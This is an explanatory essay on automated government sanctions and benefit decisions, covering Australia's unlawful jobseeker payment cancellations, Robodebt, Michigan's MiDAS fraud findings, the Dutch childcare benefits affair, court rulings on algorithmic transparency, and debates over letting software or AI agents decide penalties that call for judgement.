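As a safeguard, the same 2022 Act required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules covering matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the Secretary had not issued it. DEWR said it had delayed the framework to keep it consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions after Robodebt. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026.

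The system had other faults besides the cancellations. DEWR had found an error in April 2020 that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. That error and a similar one affected 1,165 jobseekers, and fixing them caused a third. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an independent review for the department, concluded that it could give no assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions. The review also compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. According to InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*, none of the four relies heavily on automation, and they use it mostly for analysis rather than enforcement.

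### Ten months to stop

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped at the first warning but had no doubt that it knew enough to stop by March. By continuing, the department left jobseekers to bear the risk that it was wrong. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over time, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' warning, and more than 100 after the draft advice. The department could have reversed a pause fairly easily, but a jobseeker who loses their flat after four weeks without income may not get it back.

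Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically after the Secretary had decided to pause cancellations. Their cases fell under a different section, which applies to people who do not re-establish contact with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The Secretary paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024. DEWR did not brief the Ombudsman about the unlawful decisions until late November. In February 2025, seven months after the pause began, Services Australia was still warning jobseekers by letter that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

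### Who would have kept their payment?

DEWR reviewed all the cancellations and chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964, averaging about A$1,440 each.

By the department's own assessment, about two-thirds of the people affected should have kept their payment, which is unusually direct evidence of how much the missing judgement mattered. The estimate is rough, because the reviewers were reconstructing decisions up to three years old from incomplete records, and the department was assessing its own mistake. The other 313 cases are harder to interpret. Some of these people might have lost the payment under a lawful process too, but the reviewers also looked for evidence of loss, so others may have had too little evidence in their files.

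The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this remedy unfair. All 964 people had suffered an unlawful cancellation, regardless of how a lawful process might have ended. DEWR's first letter did not tell people when or why the cancellation had happened, yet people the department turned down had to find old information to get that decision changed. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman recommended that, before deciding on compensation, the department invite people to describe all their losses, including stress, and help them do so.

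The follow-up report also shows that much was decided before an official considered an excuse. First Nations people were 46 per cent of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled but 16 per cent of those using the employment service. The automated cancellation alone is unlikely to explain this gap, since the software cancelled the payment of everyone whose third excuse an official had rejected. The gap probably arose earlier, in who received demerits, who entered the Penalty Zone and whose explanations officials accepted.

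Providers made many of those earlier decisions, often badly. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 jobseekers and found that 51 per cent could not meet the requirements their providers had set. In most of these cases the jobseeker had disclosed something new. In the interviews the Ombudsman reviewed, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and how willing they were to tell a stranger about their lives. Someone who did not mention a violent partner could reach a third penalty even if every official had followed the procedure.

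### Who answered for it?

The Ombudsman directed the findings at the two agencies and the office of Secretary. The first report's recommendations included annual training on discretion and a "placemat" showing staff who does what when the government drafts a law. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted all the recommendations. The deeming provision made clear which office-holder could stop the cancellations, but it gave that person no reason to look at them before the lawyers warned of a problem.

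In December 2025 the government promised to add human decision-makers who would consider each jobseeker's circumstances before their payment was reduced or cancelled because they had not met requirements. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR also undertook to remove automation "where required by law". In August 2026 DEWR's Secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until these safeguards were in place, probably in early 2027.

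Other penalties have already returned. On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancellations for people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspensions for refusing work. Duggan had made this conditional on system tests, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, nevertheless objected that the agencies can again cancel payments "without human oversight". In an earlier statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), it said there were more than 80,000 cancellations under the returning rules in a single year before the pause. If the campaigners are right about both points, the strongest human safeguard will cover a penalty that ended fewer than 1,000 payments in over two years, but not a far more common one.

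### Robodebt

Robodebt relied from the start on an unlawful method of calculating debts. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the scheme to claim back benefits from people whose tax records suggested they had earned more than they had reported. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The scheme therefore divided the yearly total equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

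Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her income evenly over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She then seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while she was on benefits, although she earned nothing in that time.

The agency asked people to explain such discrepancies, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they did not reply or could not find the evidence, it used the averaged figure and demanded repayment, often with a 10 per cent penalty. This reversed the burden of proof by making recipients disprove debts that the government should have had to prove.

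In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averaging this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal went to cabinet in 2015 without that warning. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department running the scheme, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In a sealed chapter, it referred other people for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

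The commission, as quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, also wrote that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". An official who knew the woman had lost her job might well have questioned her debt. But staff had also used averaging in the scheme's early manual phase, and an official who followed instructions would have calculated the same false income. Automation let the government apply the method to far more people. In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

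### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan let software decide that people had committed fraud. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the records conflicted, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer, but many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they didn't answer, the system could record a finding of fraud.

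People had to repay the overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount. The state could take the penalty from their wages and tax refunds. As with the IRS's computer-generated negligence penalties, the law required a finding about the person's state of mind, and the system inferred it from mismatched records and failure to respond.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015:

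| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases had produced the more widely quoted figure of 93 per cent.

Human involvement seems to have helped a great deal, though the comparison is imperfect because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. But if staff had handled the computer-only cases and made errors at the same rate as in their own, about 17,700 of those people would still have been wrongly found to have committed fraud. Employees working from the same mismatched records and unanswered questionnaire can easily make the same mistake as the software.

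The agency stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in 2015. Claimants sued, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state itself then agreed to pay US$20 million to settle the case, about nine years after the system's launch.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model used non-Dutch nationality as one of its factors. Amnesty International studied the model in 2021 and reported that officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They had the family's file and knew the score was high, but could not tell whether nationality had contributed to it.

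The consequences depended on the recovery rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and fallen €200 short on its share could have to repay all of it. Some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Families the authority accused of intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

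The full-recovery rule came from officials' reading of the legislation, not from software. For years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed with that reading. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could take proportionality into account. The model was also only one of the ways parents came under suspicion. A team investigating childminding agencies had stopped payments to whole groups of parents because of the agency they used.

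In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, Parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government took political responsibility by resigning the following month, but that did not establish who should have stopped the authority from reclaiming €10,000 over a shortfall of €200. Nearly everyone with the power to object had treated the rule as settled law.

### Would a reviewer have prevented the harm?

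| Case | Where the critical choice was made | What the front-line official decided |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Compliance Framework | Between policy staff, lawyers and Services Australia, before the law changed | Whether there was an excuse |
| Robodebt | Among senior officials and ministers, who adopted averaging | Often nothing |
| Michigan | In the design that treated silence as a sign of fraud | In most cases, nothing |
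| Dutch childcare benefits | In the strict reading of the recovery law, and in the choice of risk factors | Whether the parents' records were in order |

If a careful official with plenty of time had reviewed every file and followed the agency's instructions, any remaining harm would have come from the instructions. In Robodebt, most of the harm would have remained, because the instructions were to average income. In the Dutch case, such an official might have cleared more of the families the model had wrongly flagged, but could not have reduced the bill for families whose paperwork had a real gap. In Michigan, perhaps half of the wrongful findings would have disappeared, on the agency's own figures.

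Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, about two-thirds of the people affected should apparently have kept their payments, but a careful official would have cancelled those payments too. The agencies had left their procedures unchanged, so an official who followed them would have stopped after rejecting the person's excuse, without reaching the second question that the law now required officials to consider. More reviewers would have helped only if someone had first told them about that question. The fault therefore lay in the instructions as well as the software, even though the instructions left out a step that required human judgement.

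Automation still makes a bad rule worse. Applying such a rule by hand takes many people, and some of them will notice that the results are absurd. During Robodebt, front-line staff told their superiors that the debts were wrong, but the scheme continued for years because those staff had no power to stop it.

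## How can a person contest an automated sanction?

People can usually appeal an automated sanction as they would any other penalty. They have to find out that software played a part, learn which facts and which rule the agency relied on, object before the deadline, and reach someone who can reverse the decision. Some will give up if they have to pay in the meantime. European courts have made it harder to keep the logic of automated decisions secret. However, a successful objection normally corrects only one case, even when thousands of others contain the same error.

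### Finding out that software played a part

A penalty notice from a program can look the same as one from an official. Under Recommendation 2024-5, which ACUS adopted in December 2024, an American enforcement agency that notifies someone of a step it has taken in an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution should specify whether an algorithmic tool gave it a meaningful basis for that step. The agency should also list on its website the tools it meaningfully uses to look for breaches, along with the sources and nature of their data. It should have an effective process for complaints about a tool or its results, so that it can respond or correct the problem.

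The notices would reach people early, so a firm could learn that a model had picked it for an audit even if officials did all the work afterwards. The public list would help lawyers and journalists see whether problems in separate cases come from the same tool. But ACUS can only advise, and each agency would decide for itself which uses are meaningful. The complaints process does not have to pause or cancel a sanction. ACUS also does not ask for an official to sign off on each case, though it does ask agencies to consider whether a tool hands decision-making authority to an automated system, and to train staff who rely on its output. Someone could therefore receive a notice, complain and still not know who had decided to penalise them.

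Australia's new duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, is binding but gives people less. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), an issues paper from the country's privacy regulator, sets out what federal agencies and larger businesses must add to their privacy policies. They must describe the kinds of decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, if those decisions could significantly affect a person's rights or interests. They must also list the kinds of personal information the programs use.

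Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, a law firm's guide, points out that the duty applies even if a human makes the final decision. An agency therefore can't avoid it just by calling its tool "decision support". The duty would cover even a spreadsheet formula that ranks callers to a domestic violence hotline if staff rely heavily on the ranking, but not one that only works out a caller's age.

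The duty doesn't require agencies to notify the person affected, and it creates no right to request details or contest the result. A driver who receives a fine would have to read the agency's privacy policy and guess whether it describes their case. By contrast, since July 2026, Western Australia's privacy law has required the bodies it covers to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain the automation on request and let people ask for human intervention.

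Earlier disclosure rules have not worked well in Australia. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 federal agencies with statutory permission to automate decisions. Only 17 per cent disclosed in their published information that they did so. Another 9 per cent seemed to be automating decisions without disclosing it. The regulator couldn't tell from public sources whether the remaining 74 per cent were automating decisions, and some of them may never have used their permission.

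In Britain, people can ask a public authority how it uses automated tools. In December 2023 Tom Elsbury, who runs a business specialising in tax relief for research and development, asked HMRC how its team that checks claims for this relief used language models. Companies and their advisers had shown him HMRC letters with American spellings and arguments that did not fit the facts of the claim. HMRC first replied that it held the information but would not release it. Eight months later, it instead refused to confirm or deny that it held any, and the Information Commissioner accepted this.

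In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal overturned the Commissioner's decision. HMRC had twice confirmed that it held the information, and the tribunal thought it was too late to take that back. It gave HMRC 35 working days to state whether it held each part of what Elsbury had requested, and then either to supply it or to give grounds for refusing.

The ruling therefore did not oblige HMRC to reveal how it uses AI. *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used*, an article by the tax advisers Azets, says HMRC's response showed that the research team is part of its plans for AI but gave no details about limiting caseworkers' informal use. The tribunal did find that HMRC's letters indicated the use of AI, but HMRC was not a party, the Commissioner did not attend, and nobody challenged Elsbury's evidence. American spelling is also fairly weak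 evidence that a program wrote a letter.

Freedom of information law puts the burden on the agency to justify withholding information, but only after someone has become suspicious enough to ask for it. Elsbury needed almost 20 months to win the right to a proper answer, which is too long for a person who has 30 days to appeal against a penalty.

### Learning the facts and the rule

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that heard her case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

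In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and can challenge the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because few people could follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the outcome.

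A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

The same right applies if a regulator's software alone penalises an individual, although legislation can restrict it where this is necessary and proportionate. Suppose the taxi operator learns that, without the fraud conviction, he would not have been in the riskiest one per cent. He can then check whether the conviction is his or belongs to someone with the same name. But the explanation covers only the score, not why an eight-year-old conviction makes him unfit to hold a licence now. He needs the regulator's reasons for that, as does a company,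 which can't use the GDPR right.

An explanation to one person also can't show whether a program applies the law correctly to everyone else. This was at issue in a dispute over BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on Spanish electricity bills. BOSCO deals with a benefit, not a sanction, but software that calculates penalties raises the same problem. In 2018 the Spanish transparency foundation Civio asked for BOSCO's source code. The ministry eventually supplied a description of how the program works and a set of test cases, but not the code. The first court to hear the case thought this was enough because a public body made the decision, not the program, so a rejected applicant could always appeal and show that they qualified.

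Spain's supreme court disagreed in September 2025 (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO reports whether that person meets the requirements, but gives no specific reasons if they don't. The court thought this made errors harder to find, and that automation multiplies each error. Only the code could show exactly whether the program's instructions matched the law. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that the foundation had found significant errors in 2019 that kept eligible people from receiving the discount.

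The Austrian and Spanish rulings require different kinds of disclosure because the people asking had different needs. A formula would have been of little use to the phone customer, while Civio needed more than a short explanation to audit a program. Both kinds of disclosure can matter for the same penalty. In the example of the 200-euro fine for a late annual return, the notice might correctly state that the registry logged the return on 1 April. But a company that filed at 11:30 p.m. on 31 March might need someone to read the code to discover that the program records times in the wrong time zone.

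In the Spanish ruling, the Tribunal Supremo held that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, but it did not open every public program to inspection. It gave weight to the discount's role in protecting poorer households. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), an article in a Spanish law journal, argues for a broader rule that would hold public algorithms to the same standards of transparency as regulations, because both settle decisions in advance. The argument is convincing for software that applies fixed rules, since people in practice face the program's version of the rule. The code of a statistical model would reveal much less, so an auditor would also need to examine the training data and test results.

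Winning a right to the code also does not guarantee receiving it. At the end of 2025, Civio still did not have the code it had requested more than seven years earlier.

Normally the agency must prove the breach and the recipient must prove any excuse. For example, the registry would have to show that the return arrived late, and the company would have to show that its director was ill. Robodebt reversed this by making people disprove debts, and American food-stamp retailers generally have to prove in court that they did not traffic in benefits. This is especially harsh when the agency's case comes from software, because the agency holds both the records and the means of checking them.

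### Reaching someone who can reverse it

An American food-stamp retailer has ten days to answer a charge letter. People who miss a deadline usually have to show a good reason before an agency or tribunal will consider a late objection. This is hardest for people who never saw the notice, because they have to prove that they didn't see it. The agency is better placed to prove delivery. It could record whether the person opened an electronic notice, and try a letter or phone call before treating silence as acceptance.

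Getting help can cost more than the sum in dispute. Elsbury told the First-tier Tribunal that some small businesses with claims of £5,000 to £10,000 chose to repay the relief with interest because answering HMRC would take too much time, stress and money. He had a commercial interest in the subject, but the problem he described is plausible, because a business that expects to spend £6,000 defending a £5,000 claim will sensibly give up even if it is certain to win.

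Elsbury also said small businesses struggled to find anyone responsible. Larger companies dealt with a named caseworker, while smaller ones wrote to a central email address and received unsigned replies. Several officials might work on the same case and repeat or contradict each other. HMRC handled challenges to these smaller claims only in writing.

A named contact helps only if that person can change the result. The electricity companies that use BOSCO can tell applicants that they failed the check, but not why, and they can't change the program's answer. An agency that sends complaints to a call centre creates the same problem if the staff can only read out what is on the screen. People who ask for human intervention under British data protection law should not have to prove an error first, because finding the error is the reviewer's job.

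Whether a sanction takes effect during a challenge depends on the statute. An American taxpayer who petitions the Tax Court in time can generally dispute a penalty before the IRS collects it, but disqualification from the food-stamp programme takes effect immediately. In many other cases, the recipient has to persuade the agency or a court to suspend the sanction, which may require evidence of serious harm. Employers in Spain face a different pressure because they lose the prompt-payment discount if they object.

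There is a good case for suspending payment of a fully automated sanction as soon as someone objects, because until then no official has considered it. If people have to pay first, the agency also has less reason to decide quickly. Some would object just to delay payment, but the agency could charge interest when an objection fails. A sanction that protects others from immediate danger, such as an order to stop driving a taxi with defective brakes, should still take effect at once, and an official should look at any objection within days.

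### Does disclosure help people evade the rules?

HMRC argued in Elsbury's case that releasing details of its methods could help people avoid its checks. The Commissioner agreed that uncertainty about what HMRC held would deter fraudsters, because they could be less confident of success. The Commissioner was "not persuaded" that the public interest in an answer was particularly compelling, according to Ropes & Gray's *When tax meets automation*.

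The First-tier Tribunal found no evidence for the claimed risk. It also thought the secrecy might be doing harm, since the recent fall in claims could be due as much to honest businesses giving up as to fraudsters doing so. HMRC's more detailed arguments are in a confidential annex, so outsiders can't fully judge them. But Elsbury's most basic question was whether the team used language models at all, and it is hard to see how a yes or no answer would help a fraudster.

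Other kinds of disclosure are riskier:

| What the agency reveals | How it could help an evader | How it could help someone contesting a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The exact criteria for choosing targets | Considerably, if people can change their data without changing their conduct | A little, once investigators have found a breach |
| That it uses a tool, and the general sources of its data | Very little | It shows what kinds of error to look for |
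| The facts and rule behind a sanction | Usually very little | They need this to answer the case |

An employer who knew the injury rate that led to an inspection under OSHA's old target list could avoid one by making the workplace safer, which is what the agency wanted, or by leaving injuries out of its reports. An agency therefore has a reasonable case for keeping its current cut-off secret, though it could publish old ones and let an independent auditor see the current one. ACUS similarly asks agencies to publish their tools and data sources but doesn't require them to publish thresholds.

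The registry can explain a late-filing fine by revealing that the return arrived on 2 April. This doesn't help anyone evade the law, because the deadline is already public and the only way to avoid the fine is to file on time.

The distinction is less clear when a pattern is itself the evidence. A dishonest shopkeeper who learns that round amounts look suspicious can charge $97.43 next time. The US Department of Agriculture still has to disclose the pattern to disqualify the shop, because otherwise the owner would have nothing to respond to. It can limit evasion by looking for several patterns, changing them over time and inspecting some shops at random.

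The Dutch government also used the evasion argument to defend SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret because people might adjust their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court could not check how the model worked, and the law did not require the authorities to notify people the system had flagged. SyRI was a targeting tool, so the ruling shows that secrecy has limits even where the evasion argument is strongest. But the court did not order the government to publish the model. It found the safeguards too weak for such an intrusive system, so some secrecy may still be lawful if independent experts can examine the model.

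In the BOSCO case, the government worried that hackers would exploit the source code. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes a government report claiming that outsiders who knew the code could attack the system, use it to mine cryptocurrency or even reach the tax agency's data. The Tribunal Supremo did not dismiss security concerns in general, but it held that merely asserting that disclosure makes weaknesses more serious was not enough. The agency has to show a specific danger, as it does when it raises concerns about evasion. Openness can also make software safer by letting outsiders find its faults.

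### One objection, thousands of similar cases

Suppose an agency's software sends 2,800 wrong notices, each for €200, and one recipient in ten objects successfully. The agency cancels 280 notices, but the other 2,520 stand, and it collects €504,000 that nobody owed.

If one in ten sanctioned people gets the sanction overturned, this could mean that everyone objected and the reviewers rejected most of the objections, or that few people objected and nearly all of them won. The agency would need better reviewers in the first case and clearer notices in the second, so it should publish how many people object as well as how many succeed.

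Good figures on how often sanctions are overturned are scarce when software issues the sanction. The Fresno researchers counted calls about water fines but not successful disputes, and Queensland's camera figures do not show how many fines the state later withdrew. Michigan's unemployment agency learned how many of its computer's fraud findings were wrong by reviewing them all rather than waiting for each person to appeal.

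The registry should correct similar penalties automatically if they share a cause. Once one company has shown that the program uses the wrong time zone, the registry can search its records for every return logged just after midnight. The software that sent the notices can cancel them and refund the money. Making each company object separately would save the registry very little work, let it keep money it knows it should not have, and favour companies that can afford an accountant.

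But the agency may not be able to tell which cases are alike. If one company wins because its director was in hospital, that reason doesn't apply to the others. A website outage on the last day for filing is harder to deal with, because it prevented some companies from filing on time while others would have been late anyway, and the records may not show which are which. Cancelling every penalty would let off some companies that deserved one. This seems acceptable for €200 fines but not for licence suspensions, because cancelling them all could put unsafe drivers back on the road.

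Suppose 1,800 of the 2,800 wrong notices came from the time zone error and 1,000 from overlooked personal circumstances. If the agency cancels all 1,800 and one in ten of the remaining 1,000 recipients objects successfully, 900 wrong notices stand instead of 2,520. The agency can reduce that number further by writing to those who may have had a similar excuse and inviting them to explain, much as the Australian ombudsman recommended for jobseekers after the unlawful cancellations.

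When a person's objection succeeds, the agency should check whether the cause was specific to that person. If the software or data was at fault, the agency should have to show that the remaining penalties are sound, since their recipients may not know about the fault. But if the fault made other penalties too small, the agency should not raise them automatically, because the recipients would face a new demand and would need notice and a chance to answer it.

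## Should software decide sanctions that call for judgement?

Some sanctions depend on a choice that no formula settles, such as whether a taxi operator is still fit to hold a licence. The case for giving that choice to software is fairly strong, because officials are slow and often disagree with each other. The best argument against it is that someone who loses their livelihood should be able to find a person who chose that outcome and has to answer for it, however accurate the software is.

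### The case for automation

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, argues that we should compare software with the officials who do the job now, not with an ideal decision-maker. He cites a 2011 study of disability benefit claims decided by the 15 most active judges in one US Social Security office. The share of claims each judge granted ranged from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. Unless the judges received very different cases, a claimant's result depended heavily on which judge they got. Officials who choose penalties could easily vary as much.

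Coglianese also thinks automation serves administrative law's traditional aims of stopping officials from neglecting their duties or favouring particular interests. Software has no interests of its own, and its designers must define its objective precisely enough to express mathematically. Outsiders can then dispute that objective more easily than an official's private preferences.

He does not see the duty to give reasons as a serious obstacle either. An agency that penalises a food company for storing perishable food too warm has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works. In his view, an agency could similarly explain in general terms what its model was designed to do and show that it had passed proper tests.

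The thermometer comparison works poorly for judgements. We can check one thermometer against another, but a finding that someone is unfit to drive a taxi only against what other people would have concluded. A model trained on the Social Security judges' decisions would treat similar claimants alike, but its standard would come from judges who disagreed greatly, and the study does not show which of them was right.

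Consistency matters even when there is no single right penalty. If two operators with nearly identical records receive a warning and a three-month suspension, the suspended operator has a fair complaint even if the law allowed both penalties.

### The case against

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, made an early case against automation in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She concluded that agencies could automate decisions governed by fixed rules but should leave open-ended standards to people. Agencies normally consult the public when they make rules and hear the person affected when they decide a case. A program that decides thousands of cases in effect does both, and the agency may follow neither procedure. In Colorado, programmers mistranslated hundreds of benefit rules into code, which changed the rules in practice without any public process.

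That conclusion partly reflected what software could do in 2008, when programmers had to turn a standard into fixed rules before a computer could apply it. A language model can apply the words "fit and proper" to a case file without such rules. Citron's point about procedure still holds, because the model's treatment of old convictions affects every operator and the public never had a say in it. But an agency could address this by publishing how the model treats typical cases and consulting on it, which is more scrutiny than officials' rules of thumb usually get.

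Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures give agencies discretion because of their expertise and their ability to adapt to circumstances that no statute foresaw. If an agency hands its judgement to software that its staff cannot explain or adjust, it loses the qualities that justified its power. Karanicolas cites their work when he warns that growing use of AI in enforcement may diminish agencies' expertise and "essential human character".

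The point about expertise can also support automation. Coglianese cites the US Veterans Administration, which adopted a model to identify patients at high risk of suicide because it outperformed experienced psychiatrists. The point about adaptability is harder to answer, because staff who have stopped deciding cases may not notice when new circumstances call for different decisions. But that only justifies having people decide some of the cases.

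Neither argument shows that each person has a right to a human decision. Aziz Huq, another American law professor, considered the possible grounds for such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and rejected it as a general rule. He argues that human reasoning is opaque too, and that people make many of the important choices when they design the software. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, roughly one made by software that its operators have tested for error and bias. Coglianese likewise warns that a right to a human decision could force the public to accept officials' flaws.

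Huq's alternative assumes that someone can recognise an error, which is easy when a number plate was misread but hard when a suspension was merely too harsh. The alternative also protects people mainly on average, so the taxi operator can't tell from a low error rate whether the model was right about him.

### If the model is more accurate

Suppose a regulator decides 1,000 licence cases a year. An experienced panel re-examines them all and disagrees with the officials in 100 cases and with a model in 50. If the panel is right, keeping the officials instead of using the model means 50 more wrong decisions a year.

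The panel's judgement is only a proxy for the right answer, and neither figure would reveal a prejudice that the panel and the model share. The errors may also affect different people. The officials' 100 mistakes might be spread across many kinds of operators, while all 50 of the model's might concern operators with old convictions. That would be unfair to those operators, although the regulator could correct one recurring error more easily than 100 unrelated ones.

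Even a model that always matched the panel would lack legal authority, just as a law student who could predict every sentence a court would pass couldn't send anyone to prison. A legislature can grant software that authority, as Australia's deeming provisions do. But when the law allows anything from a warning to the loss of a licence, someone has to decide how harsh the response should be. A model trained on past cases repeats old choices, even if nobody has considered whether they are still appropriate.

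The right to a hearing has two purposes. One is to bring out the facts, and software that reads every letter in full may do this better than a hurried official. The other is to let people put their case to someone who listens. Coglianese suggests that courts develop a right to human empathy to serve this second purpose. Officials freed from paperwork could spend more time with the people affected while software made the decisions.

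Australian aged care shows the risk of separating the job of assessing a case from the power to decide it. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has used information collected by human assessors to classify how much support people can get. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and were put at a lower level of support, and the assessors could not override the result. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. A hearing or review needs someone who can change the result, so a person must make the final decision.

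The duty to give reasons is a weaker objection to automated sanctions when the model is very good, because a regulator can test how much a fraud conviction affected the model's recommendation, which it can't do with an official's mind. But reasons also commit an agency in later cases. If an official writes that an eight-year-old conviction does not justify suspension, the next operator can rely on that. Reasons drafted by a model can commit the agency in this way only if someone there adopts them.

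The prospect of dismissal gives an official a reason to take care, and through ministers it gives voters some control over how officials punish. An agency can't discipline a model in this way. It could discipline whoever approved the software, but that person would be answering for its general performance, not for the suspension of a particular operator. The agency can switch the software off, but removing it can be difficult, and Karanicolas recommends planning for failing systems so that agencies are willing to retire them. Officials can also refuse an order that they think is unlawful, although the same independence lets them favour a friend, which is one of the risks that Coglianese hopes automation will reduce.

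These objections justify accepting some extra errors when a sanction could end someone's livelihood, but not an unlimited number. It would be hard to defend relying on officials who got 400 of the 1,000 cases wrong when a model got only 50 wrong. For a small penalty that the agency can refund, it may be enough to let the person reach someone with the power to change it. For a long suspension, an official should decide, then reconsider if the model's result differs. That would give the regulator much of the model's consistency.

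### The Financial Conduct Authority's agents

The FCA plans a similar division of work. Its chief executive, Rathi, said in a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), that the regulator was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The FCA's data sets grow by a billion rows a day, and Rathi wants to combine the technology with supervisors' judgement to tackle market abuse faster.

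In October he turned to casework. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), his draft speech suggested that AI agents could review cases, combine firms' returns with other intelligence, and flag gaps or worrying details for staff. Human specialists would still judge possible market manipulation by AI and risks to the wider financial system. The draft gave no timetable.

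The FCA has a practical reason to want the help, because it regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise roughly 60,000 more businesses for compliance with money laundering rules, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). The expanded supervision still needs legislation, and the FCA expects to phase it in from late 2028.

Reserving difficult judgements for people works only if someone recognises which cases are difficult. If an agent reads a file and flags nothing, staff may treat the case as easy. Random checks would help, as they do with targeting tools.

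It is also unclear how far the agents will go. *UK FCA unveils agentic AI projects that will shape the future* (Prickett, 2026) describes the FCA as becoming an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to intervene rapidly when it spots problems. An intervention could be a phone call or a ban on taking new customers. Software could reasonably prompt the call, but the ban requires a judgement about the firm.

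### Australia's "evaluative determinations"

Australia went further in a 2026 bill to reform its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability. The bill proposed letting computer systems make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reports that the explanatory memorandum defined these as cases of "a discretion being exercised", an evaluative judgement being made or "a state of mind being formed".

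Decisions about disability funding are not sanctions, but the definition would fit most discretionary penalties. The British tax penalty in Khan Properties, for example, depended on an officer's opinion of the right amount, and an opinion is a state of mind. German law forbids full automation of discretionary decisions, and Australia's legislative drafters treat discretion as a warning sign against automation.

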